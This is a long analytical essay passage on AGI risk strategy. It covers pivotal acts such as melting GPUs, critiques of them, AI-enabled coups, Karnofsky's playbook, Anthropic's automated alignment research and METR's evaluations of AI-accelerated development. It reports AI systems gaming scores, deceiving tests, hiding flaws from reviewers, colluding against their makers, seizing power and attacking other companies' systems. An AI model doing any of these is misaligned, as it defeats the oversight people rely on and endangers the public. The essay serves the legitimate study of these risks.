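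A long list like this can make failure look more certain than it is. Suppose ten things have to go right. If humanity is competent at handling AGI, each goes right 95% of the time, and otherwise each goes right half the time. With a 30% chance of competence, each thing has about a 64% chance of going right. Multiplying ten of these chances gives about 1%, but the real chance of success is about 18%, because the ten things tend to go right together. Soares accepts that the items on his list are correlated. He is pessimistic mainly because he rates humanity's competence so low, citing the American government's response to COVID-19.

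### What counts as a pivotal act

MIRI's outline depends on a pivotal act, a single large action that uses AGI to stop others from building a catastrophic AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term more broadly for an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry sets a high standard because people can argue that almost any work is relevant to the danger. For example, someone could argue that driverless lorries cause unemployment, which slows economic growth, which makes countries more hostile and so more likely to race for AGI. Each link may be real, but a paper about lorry drivers would be only one of thousands of tiny influences.

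Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace comes up. The aces are superintelligences, and a red ace is good for humanity while a black one is a catastrophe. Curing cancer or proving a famous theorem wouldn't change the chance of a red ace. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% would be very valuable, but the change is too small to be pivotal. Raising it from 10% to 90% would be pivotal.

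In one of Arbital's examples, developers keep an AGI from modelling human minds in any detail, then have it build a device that scans brains and runs them as software. They copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do 27 years of thinking in a day, and more than 1,600 years in the two months the example group has left. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but the act is pivotal because they would have almost unlimited time to check their work while everyone else was still rushing.

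Yudkowsky's best-known example is more violent. A wiki entry also called *Pivotal act* describes it as building self-replicating "nanosystems" (molecular-scale machines) and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that most AI developers rely on.

Neither example involves installing an AI that governs permanently. MIRI's founders originally wanted to build such an AI, which they called a sovereign. It would have to understand human values well enough to shape the whole future, whereas an AGI that melts chips needs to know only what to melt and when to stop. If it succeeds, people still have to choose their future, and they can change their minds later.

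The difference is smaller in practice, because factories would replace the melted chips. Someone would have to close the factories or monitor their customers throughout the stable period. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, and a successful pivotal act might need a similar institution to remain effective.

### What the example group would have to do

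The example group would have to stop every project that could soon build an AGI, including any it didn't know about. Suppose there are 20 of them, and the group's method has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it stops them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The group would therefore do better to attack something every project needs, and chips are an obvious target. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming chip has enough computing power to train a human-level system, the group would have to reach the chips in people's homes as well.

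To melt the chips, the AGI would have to design machines nobody has built and predict how they would behave outside a laboratory. The machines would have to distinguish a chip in a data centre from a similar one in a hospital scanner, or patients could die. They would also have to stop copying themselves once they had finished. The group's 300 people couldn't fully check such a design, because if they understood it that well, they would hardly need the AGI. Hacking into rivals' computers would take less new science, but the rivals could restore their work from offline copies.

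The act could go wrong even if the AGI followed its instructions exactly. Governments would see hardware failing around the world and might mistake it for the start of a war. The group could prevent this by warning them first, but a warning would give its rivals time to hide their machines.

Copying researchers would not destroy anyone's property, and the group could test it on volunteers first. But it would also give fifty people a head start of many centuries over everyone else, and the group would have to trust that those people still wanted the same things at the end.

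### Strong enough to act, weak enough to align

An AGI that could do all this might be too strong for the group to align. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", a decisive act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. He thinks no such act exists, because preventing everyone else from building AGI takes a lot of power. If a weak system could do it, people could probably do it now without AI.

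Suppose AI ability runs from 0 to 100, and the group's chance of aligning a system starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point with each step. If a pivotal act needs an ability of 80, the group has at best a 20% chance, and it must stop at exactly 80 to get it. If it overshoots to 90 without noticing, its chance falls to 10%. If instead nobody can align a system above 70, the plan can't work. Nobody has a scale like this, but people who disagree about pivotal acts often disagree about whether the act needs a more capable system than developers can align.

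Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that did some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't think developers were on course to achieve even that.

By September 2021 he could no longer see a way for the plan to succeed. In an online discussion with invited researchers, he said there was "no obvious winnable position" and blamed technical difficulty more than politics. He expected a second developer to follow the first within three months to two years, and thought that was too little time to align a system able to stop it. He imagined that DeepMind would get AGI first and hold back, and perhaps Anthropic would too, but that the technology would then spread to Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that stole the code from each other, and one of them would make the system more powerful. He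 also believed that an idea known to 150 people in a company would inevitably leak, and the example group has twice that many people.

One of the researchers objected that this was a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he was assuming remotely plausible levels of cooperation. After a reminder from AI researcher Andrew Critch, he later added that such gloom can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. He thought at least some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

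His argument is strongest against a developer that acts alone. If the example group could persuade governments to close chip factories, it wouldn't need an AI to melt chips. A commenter on one of Critch's essays described this as a trade-off in which a developer with more political ability needs less technical ability. So there may be no weak act that a company can carry out alone, even if a weaker AI would be enough for a company with powerful allies.

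### The harm done by planning it

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) objects to planning a decisive act as well as carrying one out. He considers a developer that intends to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which for him includes hacking, threats and propaganda as well as physical sabotage. He argues that the developer will have to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and that other organisations won't want to work with it. As the project grows, its members will start to distrust each other too, because a new colleague with unusual opinions might betray the plan. If they do get a powerful AGI, they will have waited years for the chance to act and will want to take it before anyone can stop them.

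A chief executive would also have reason to fear such employees. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch points out that people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own company.

Rivals would react as soon as they heard about the plan, perhaps from a former member of the example group. A company that expects the group to destroy its computers has a strong reason to finish building AGI first. In the racing model, this is a rise in enmity, which makes a disaster more likely. The group couldn't honestly promise never to attack anyone if it believed that a pivotal act was humanity's only hope.

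Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the others. He argues that long before it has AGI, that developer will probably have other abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible. It can demonstrate these abilities to the outsiders, who can then help regulate AI. Critch does think humanity should have tools for destroying computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build such tools.

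One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan". People who favour a pivotal act have usually considered asking governments, and they expect governments to refuse. Saying that the problem is the United Nations' job doesn't help if you can't persuade the United Nations to care about AGI. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it makes the case for a pivotal act depend on a political forecast, which AGI developers have no special skill at making.

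Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. For example, they might make the internet much more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI. One country could design the devices, and others could install them on their own territory. Because the change would happen piece by piece, it would frighten people less than if one company changed the world all at once.

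Yudkowsky replied under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening any real solution would be. His questions show that sharing the work among many states doesn't remove the coercion. But states already coerce people through courts and police, and citizens have some chance to object, whereas a company that secretly attacked its rivals would act without any of these.

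Another participant in the discussion with Critch preferred creating fast copies of human minds to melting chips as a pivotal act, and warned against making such plans impossible to discuss. This matters for Critch's position because people can't persuade a plan's supporters to drop it if they can't discuss it openly.

The term "pivotal act" may itself encourage bad plans. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" means something specific* argued that it tempts people to look for heroic actions, even though people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Aviation, for example, became much safer through thousands of small corrections after accidents. Defenders of the term answer that people can't tell from a general rule like this when a situation is an exception, and that humanity may not survive an AGI accident to learn from it.

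### Problems the builders can't see

Wei Dai's criticism that would-be builders overlook safety problems they can't yet see also applies to an AGI built for one limited task. In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's original plan, Dai called task-based AGI Yudkowsky's third idea and suggested that it might be seriously wrong too.

Another participant also considered task-based AGI a bad plan, but only because it would be so hard to build, not because nobody could ever be confident it was safe. Many amateurs wrongly trust encryption they invented themselves, but that doesn't prove an expert can never know that a system will resist a particular class of attacks.

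The example group could try to estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose two teams search the AGI's design separately and each finds 20 flaws, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 are still hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

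The estimate assumes that the teams have unrelated blind spots. If both learned about alignment from the same few people, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate of how many remain hidden will be too low. Dai worries mainly about flaws that nobody yet knows how to recognise, which neither team can find.

### A group that could rule everyone

If the pivotal act succeeds, about three hundred people will control the world's only AGI and a way to stop anyone else from building one. They could use the same power to rule. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and would fail if enough of them refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders, developers could give systems hidden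 loyalties that security tests don't detect, or a few insiders could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking. The example group would have that kind of access, because its plan requires that nobody else has a comparable system.

The group's members could misuse this power without deciding to become tyrants. They might put off giving it up because an election had brought dangerous people to office, and then because the next election might. If the group kept its power for 50 years, with a 1% chance each year that someone inside took permanent control, the chance of that happening at some point would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

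Developers might also feel pressure to move too fast. In a 2024 article listed in LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index, Thomas Cederborg argues that shutting down every competing project might not gain a group much time, because of time pressure from its own members. For example, members who have dying relatives, or who expect a colleague to seize control if they wait, might want the AGI to start on much larger tasks at once.

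A takeover by people could also become an AI takeover. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily get other humans to keep it under control. If it is misaligned, it will be well placed to keep the power for itself. A group that carried out a pivotal act in secret would run the same risk. If the AI then handed control back, that would be good evidence that it was aligned, but the group would already have taken the risk.

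Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a conflict between controlling AI centrally and distributing it widely. Reserving the best systems for governments and trusted companies makes them harder for terrorists to use, but gives great power to whoever decides who is trusted. Letting everyone use them spreads that power but helps terrorists. Barak rejects both extremes. He is especially worried about plans that hand control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between AI companies, or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. The example group's act would certainly do the last two. He would consider rule by a small unelected group a bad future even if everyone were well off.

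He also doesn't expect an AI of good character to prevent a power grab. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, but an AI on a secret project may see only what its operators show it, so it often couldn't tell what its work was for. And he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to defy a government. He would rather give powerful AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee governments, so they can watch the people in charge. They couldn't do this if the example group had the only AGI.

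Barak's employer, OpenAI, makes its money by giving people access to AI, so it would benefit from the policy he favours. But one of his scenarios shows what a pivotal act might look like to outsiders. In it, governments restrict the best models after a safety incident, and America and China develop more powerful ones in secret. One side then comes to believe it has a large but temporary advantage, and gives in to the temptation to strike first. The example group would be in the same position in its last two months, though it would think of the strike as a rescue.

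Soares agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he says that it would be as tragic for a modern society to make its morals permanent as it would have been for the Romans to do so 2,000 years ago. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since he doesn't see one, he thinks whoever can prevent the catastrophe should do so, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill describes a similar goal he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. He compares it to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which settled how people would make decisions rather than what they would decide.

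Soares expects a group that can solve alignment to be sensible enough to give up its power, and says that serious alignment researchers already take this aim for granted. He therefore leaves misuse out of his estimate that ruin is more than 90% likely. He writes that the remaining risks would seem "much more moderate and tractable" once a group had overcome all the other obstacles. He also told OpenAI, in *Comments on OpenAI's “Planning for AGI and beyond”*, that accidents are a much greater risk than misuse.

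Whether Soares is right to worry so little about misuse depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a group with an aligned AGI has a 20% chance of misusing it disastrously. If alignment succeeds only 10% of the time, misalignment adds 90 percentage points of risk and misuse adds 2. If alignment succeeds 80% of the time, misalignment adds 20 points and misuse adds 16. People who are hopeful about alignment therefore have much more reason than Soares to care who controls the AGI.

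His confidence in the group's character is harder to defend. Someone can think carefully about machines and still enjoy power, and what researchers say before they have an AGI is weak evidence of what they would do with one. By the time the group succeeds, an investor or a government official may be giving the orders. The group could reduce this danger by arranging that nobody can use the AGI without the consent of several outside institutions. It would have to do this before the pivotal act, because afterwards nobody else would be strong enough to hold it to a promise.

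One critic of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* wanted governments to reach an agreement before anyone was ready to deploy AGI. Governments can agree on treaties about dangerous weapons fairly quickly. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed one in 1972. New START, a nuclear treaty between America and Russia, took about two years. Bensinger replied that there might be only one to five years between the first AI that can match top scientists and the first AI that no scientist can match. Governments could negotiate a treaty like New START within five years but not within one, unless they started before AI could match top scientists.

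## Getting through gradually

A developer that can't end the danger in one decisive act might still reduce it in many smaller steps, and share the work with other companies and governments. Holden Karnofsky divides this task into two phases. In the first, developers have to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe, which he thinks could turn out to be easy or extremely hard. In the second, the developers who can do this have to deal with others who build unsafe systems, and keep their own systems safe as these become smarter than people.

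In the second phase, a developer close to very powerful AI faces what Karnofsky calls the deployment problem, which is deciding what to do when both haste and delay are dangerous. He compares it to a race through a minefield, where each runner wants to be in front but a single mine could kill them all. He hopes that careful developers and governments will together be strong enough to stop careless ones from releasing misaligned systems, or to limit the damage those systems do.

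He calls his measures a playbook rather than a plan because he thinks each can help even if the others fail. By contrast, a project that needs to meet all six of Yudkowsky's requirements will probably fall short on at least one, even if it has a good chance of meeting each. Suppose the example group can take six measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. Together they leave 26% of the original risk, so a 50% chance of catastrophe falls to about 13%. If one measure fails completely, the chance is about 16%.

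This calculation assumes that every measure affects the main danger. If nobody can align a superintelligence with current methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, only the measures that stop people from building one would make much difference.

### Six measures for the example group

Karnofsky starts with alignment work. He wants developers to build systems with limited aims, use AI systems to check each other, and learn to inspect a system's internal reasoning. The example group could therefore use its recipe to build a system much weaker than a full AGI and have a separately trained system review what it does. The reviewer is useful only if the two systems don't cooperate against their makers. Karnofsky also warns that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than removing the risk of a catastrophe, so the group would have to spend time on faults that no customer notices.

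Threat assessment means finding out how dangerous AI systems are and showing other people the evidence. The group could deliberately train a small model to deceive it, then see whether its tests catch the deception. It would be especially convincing to find a model that misbehaved, seemed to stop after more training, and was then found, on closer inspection, to be checking each situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. Without evidence like this, the group can offer a government only its theory and its fears. A demonstration might also persuade the group's rivals to slow down. If the group found that the danger was low, it would have a better reason to go ahead.

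To avoid a race, the group could make a deal with its nearest rival. They could exchange safety results, agree to test for six months before scaling up, or merge. A deal helps if both would rather go slowly and each is hurrying only because of the other. But competition law may forbid a deal, and proposing one would hint that the group has found something worth slowing down for.

The group could also share information selectively, as Karnofsky recommends, rather than publish everything or nothing. It would share safety methods with everyone and demonstrations of dangerous abilities with people who need to see them, but it would give nobody outside the weights. Outside researchers could then look for flaws in the group's tests without learning how to build its AI. These categories overlap, though. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a careless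 company, and rivals learn what is possible from a frightening demonstration.

Global monitoring would deal with rivals that refuse to cooperate. Karnofsky imagines it growing out of rough, voluntary tests for dangerous abilities. A few companies promise not to release systems that fail the tests, others make the same promise to avoid embarrassment, and governments later write the tests into law. Eventually powerful governments watch for dangerous projects in other countries and stop them with sanctions or, in an emergency, cyberattacks.

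Even imperfect monitoring would give the group more time. If each of four rivals independently has a 30% chance of finishing an AGI within the year, the chance that at least one does is about 76%. If monitoring halves each rival's chance, that falls to about 48%. Karnofsky admits that companies could game early standards, for instance by choosing a lenient auditor, and that standards might slow down only the careful companies. The small projects that Byrnes expects would also be hard to detect because they need no large data centre.

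The last measure is defensive deployment, which means using AI, as soon as it is safe enough, to limit the harm other people's dangerous systems can do. The group's AI could find and repair security holes in power grids before a hostile AI exploited them, or help governments look for dangerous projects. It would also be harder for a misaligned system to earn money or win allies if safe systems of similar ability were already doing the work. Unlike a pivotal act, defensive deployment doesn't require the group to attack anyone's computers. It offers less protection where attack is easier than defence, as with an engineered virus, because an AI can't make people immune as easily as it can repair computers.

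Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce most of these measures. He therefore thinks it could matter a great deal whether the people running AI companies understand the danger and will accept a lower chance of winning in order to reduce it.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

Several of these measures give developers more time for alignment work, though perhaps not much more. Karnofsky thinks only months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable systems. But he also thinks a developer with a lead of several months could use its human-level systems to do a huge amount of alignment research. If those systems can't do the research, the example group's 300 people will have to do it themselves before a rival catches up.

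In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of part of this idea, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's models, acted as an automated researcher. It searched the scientific literature, proposed a way to train a fault out of another model, and carried out the training, which took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result, and Claude used the score to plan its next attempt. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

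Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* lists the ten faults:

- flattering users
- giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards
- obeying hostile instructions hidden in a text
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making things up
- social bias
- violating privacy
- "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task properly
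- hiding uncertainty

Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model goes from 60 to 90 out of 100, the method has closed 75% of the gap. The best automated methods closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the fault. They also improved scores on a test the automated researcher hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, behaviour improved in almost every combination the team examined.

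For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and the best automated methods beat theirs. On deception, the automated method closed 85% of the gap and the human one 20%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*. But the humans couldn't change their ideas after submitting them, whereas the AI could try many methods and keep the best. Diario TI reports that Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of scientific ability.

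Extra attempts can greatly improve a researcher's best result, even if the researcher learns nothing along the way. Suppose methods score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One attempt will score about 50, but the best of 50 independent attempts will score about 72. Making many attempts is still an advantage when they are cheap, and Clubic puts the cost of the automated researcher at about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human.

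In a larger experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It tried more than 50 fixes and chose one that used about 2,400 training examples. That fix closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic sells. This is impressive for two and a half days' work, although Anthropic's usual training also has to address faults that the audit didn't cover.

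Anthropic announced the study under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues have since dropped "reliably" from the paper's title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers have already described and can measure. The narrower title fits the evidence better, partly because the team hasn't yet tested whether the fixes last through further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

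The automated researchers also sometimes cheated. A later check flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, some for repeating the same method until it got a lucky score. The share could be higher among the methods developers want to use, because they will want those with the highest scores and cheating raises scores. If all 39 runs had been in the top tenth of the results, about a quarter of that tenth would have been cheats. The check also can't show how many cheats it missed.

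### Judging work that people don't understand

Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because they could then test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. They cite a 2026 argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that people judge badly, because errors will go unnoticed. Pessimists worry most about such tasks. No benchmark measures whether a system would seize power once it could, so people would have to judge an AI's work on that question by reading its arguments.

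A common reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, people who couldn't invent a new alignment method might still be able to tell whether it works.

The reply is strongest when the AI claims to have found something. If it says a certain prompt makes the example group's system lie, the group can try the prompt. But to check a claim that no such prompt exists, the group must follow the whole argument, and it could miss a false assumption, as cryptographers did in the proofs Dai describes. The group should therefore rely on its AI more to find flaws than to rule them out. It could test the AI's honesty by planting flaws and counting how many the AI reports, though an AI that recognised the planted flaws could report those and hide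 others.

Checking also limits how much time the group can save. Suppose its AI does a month's worth of human research in a day, and people can check that work in a tenth of the time, or three days. Research then goes ten times as fast as before instead of thirty, unless the group hands some of the checking to AI or skips it. A group only weeks ahead of its rivals will be tempted to do both.

It is also unclear whether AI can do the more open-ended part of the research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a study in which AI agents failed to do such research on their own. They gave up promising ideas too early and didn't use outside feedback. The study covered only two papers written by agents, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now and even weaker evidence of what it will do in a year. The example group's AGI would by definition be able to do this research, and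 the group would then have to decide how much to trust it.

### Buying time

If alignment research needs more time than competition allows, careful developers could try to slow everyone down. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown would be practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly.

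Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Studying the alignment of the models they had then was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would help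 only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
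3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

He calls this "pacing the frontier" and says it doesn't mean halting progress. He links to an open letter from employees of AI companies that is also called *Pacing the Frontier*. The evaluators matter for the later steps because a company that would slow down if others did needs a way to know whether they have slowed down.

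Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would make misuse harder but wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, because AI helps to build its successors inside the company, before any public release.

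Governments were less willing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given China a reason for suspicion because he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions might preserve the American lead that gives companies time to be careful, but China has less reason to accept limits from a rival that is trying to hold it back.

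Two agreements followed in late September. Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The United States also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Evaluators could help verify a later slowdown, and a hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but neither makes anyone develop AI more slowly.

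### What companies have carried out

In October, Anthropic began carrying out the first of Amodei's steps. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain details before publication, and METR can publicly object to the removals. Earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought much more control over what reviewers could publish.

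METR had already been studying the company under a separate arrangement, and its November report shows what such access can achieve. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

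Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development therefore no longer rested only on his company's word. In June, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". METR's finding makes that accusation harder to believe, but outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He may well be right, and withholding those details fits Karnofsky's advice on selective sharing. It also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

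On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. To limit self-improvement, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Anthropic itself would start with a 14-day wait. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

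*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right relative to a company's lead, since the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. But six weeks is very short compared with the extra year or two he wanted for alignment research. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, the company would have to stop improving them for half of every year to return to its earlier average pace.

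The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add at most 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and he wants the driver to stop.

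Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which work counts as improving a model's abilities. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, so what the rule covers depends heavily on that decision. In support of the delay, the post mentions that Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in October, when a false statement could have had legal consequences. Embedded evaluators could check both the dates and the research if Anthropic lets them see enough and publish their findings.

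### Would a careful developer know when to stop?

Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would discover its mistake.

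A reader asked Karnofsky whether a careful company that had raced to get ahead would know when to pause and move its resources to safety. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He thought that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to decide reasonably well, but that in practice they need safety standards prepared in advance. He has also noted that until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, a company can always argue that it must hurry now to have influence later.

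Anthropic does have standards of this kind, including a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic hadn't accounted for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

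METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the same question in Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' work, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

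A developer that misses an early warning may still have later chances to stop. But sixteen weeks passed between 15 July and the publication of METR's review. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it could have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about 32 weeks. A developer that stops only after outsiders have confirmed a problem will therefore have a more powerful system than the one they examined.

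The example group could promise to stop when AI doubles the speed of its research, but it would still have to decide what to do when the measurement is uncertain. According to Infobae, one index put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose the group's estimates are uncertain by the same proportions. If it stops only when the whole interval is above 2, it will carry on until its estimate reaches about 2.5. If it carries on only while the whole interval is below 2, it will stop at about 1.4. Whether it is still working at an estimate of 1.9 therefore depends on whether it requires proof that it has crossed the line or proof that it hasn't.

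In informal polls, some of Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. One person can work much faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. Forecasts may not help much either. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected such a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

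All these figures concern speed, which is easier to measure than alignment. A group could pass its speed limit with a well-aligned system, or stay far below it with a system that is deceiving everyone. To recognise a misaligned system, the group would need to agree in advance what counts as a sign of failure, such as a fault that returns after three attempts to fix it, or test results that its researchers can't explain. It should also decide who can order a halt, because in an emergency the people with the most to lose from stopping may be interpreting the evidence. Anthropic has given METR's staff the right to look and to publish, but CNA's account of the arrangement doesn't mention a right to stop a training run.

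## How leading developers responded to dangerous behaviour in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly did things on other people's computers that nobody had asked them to do. Both companies say they worry about AI catastrophes, so their responses are the closest available record of how a careful developer behaves with rivals close behind. As far as anyone knows, none of these agents could have taken over the world, so none of the incidents was a first critical try. But each raises questions that would also matter in a worse case: who noticed the problem, how long the company took to tell anyone, what it stopped and for how long, and what it changed.

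### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

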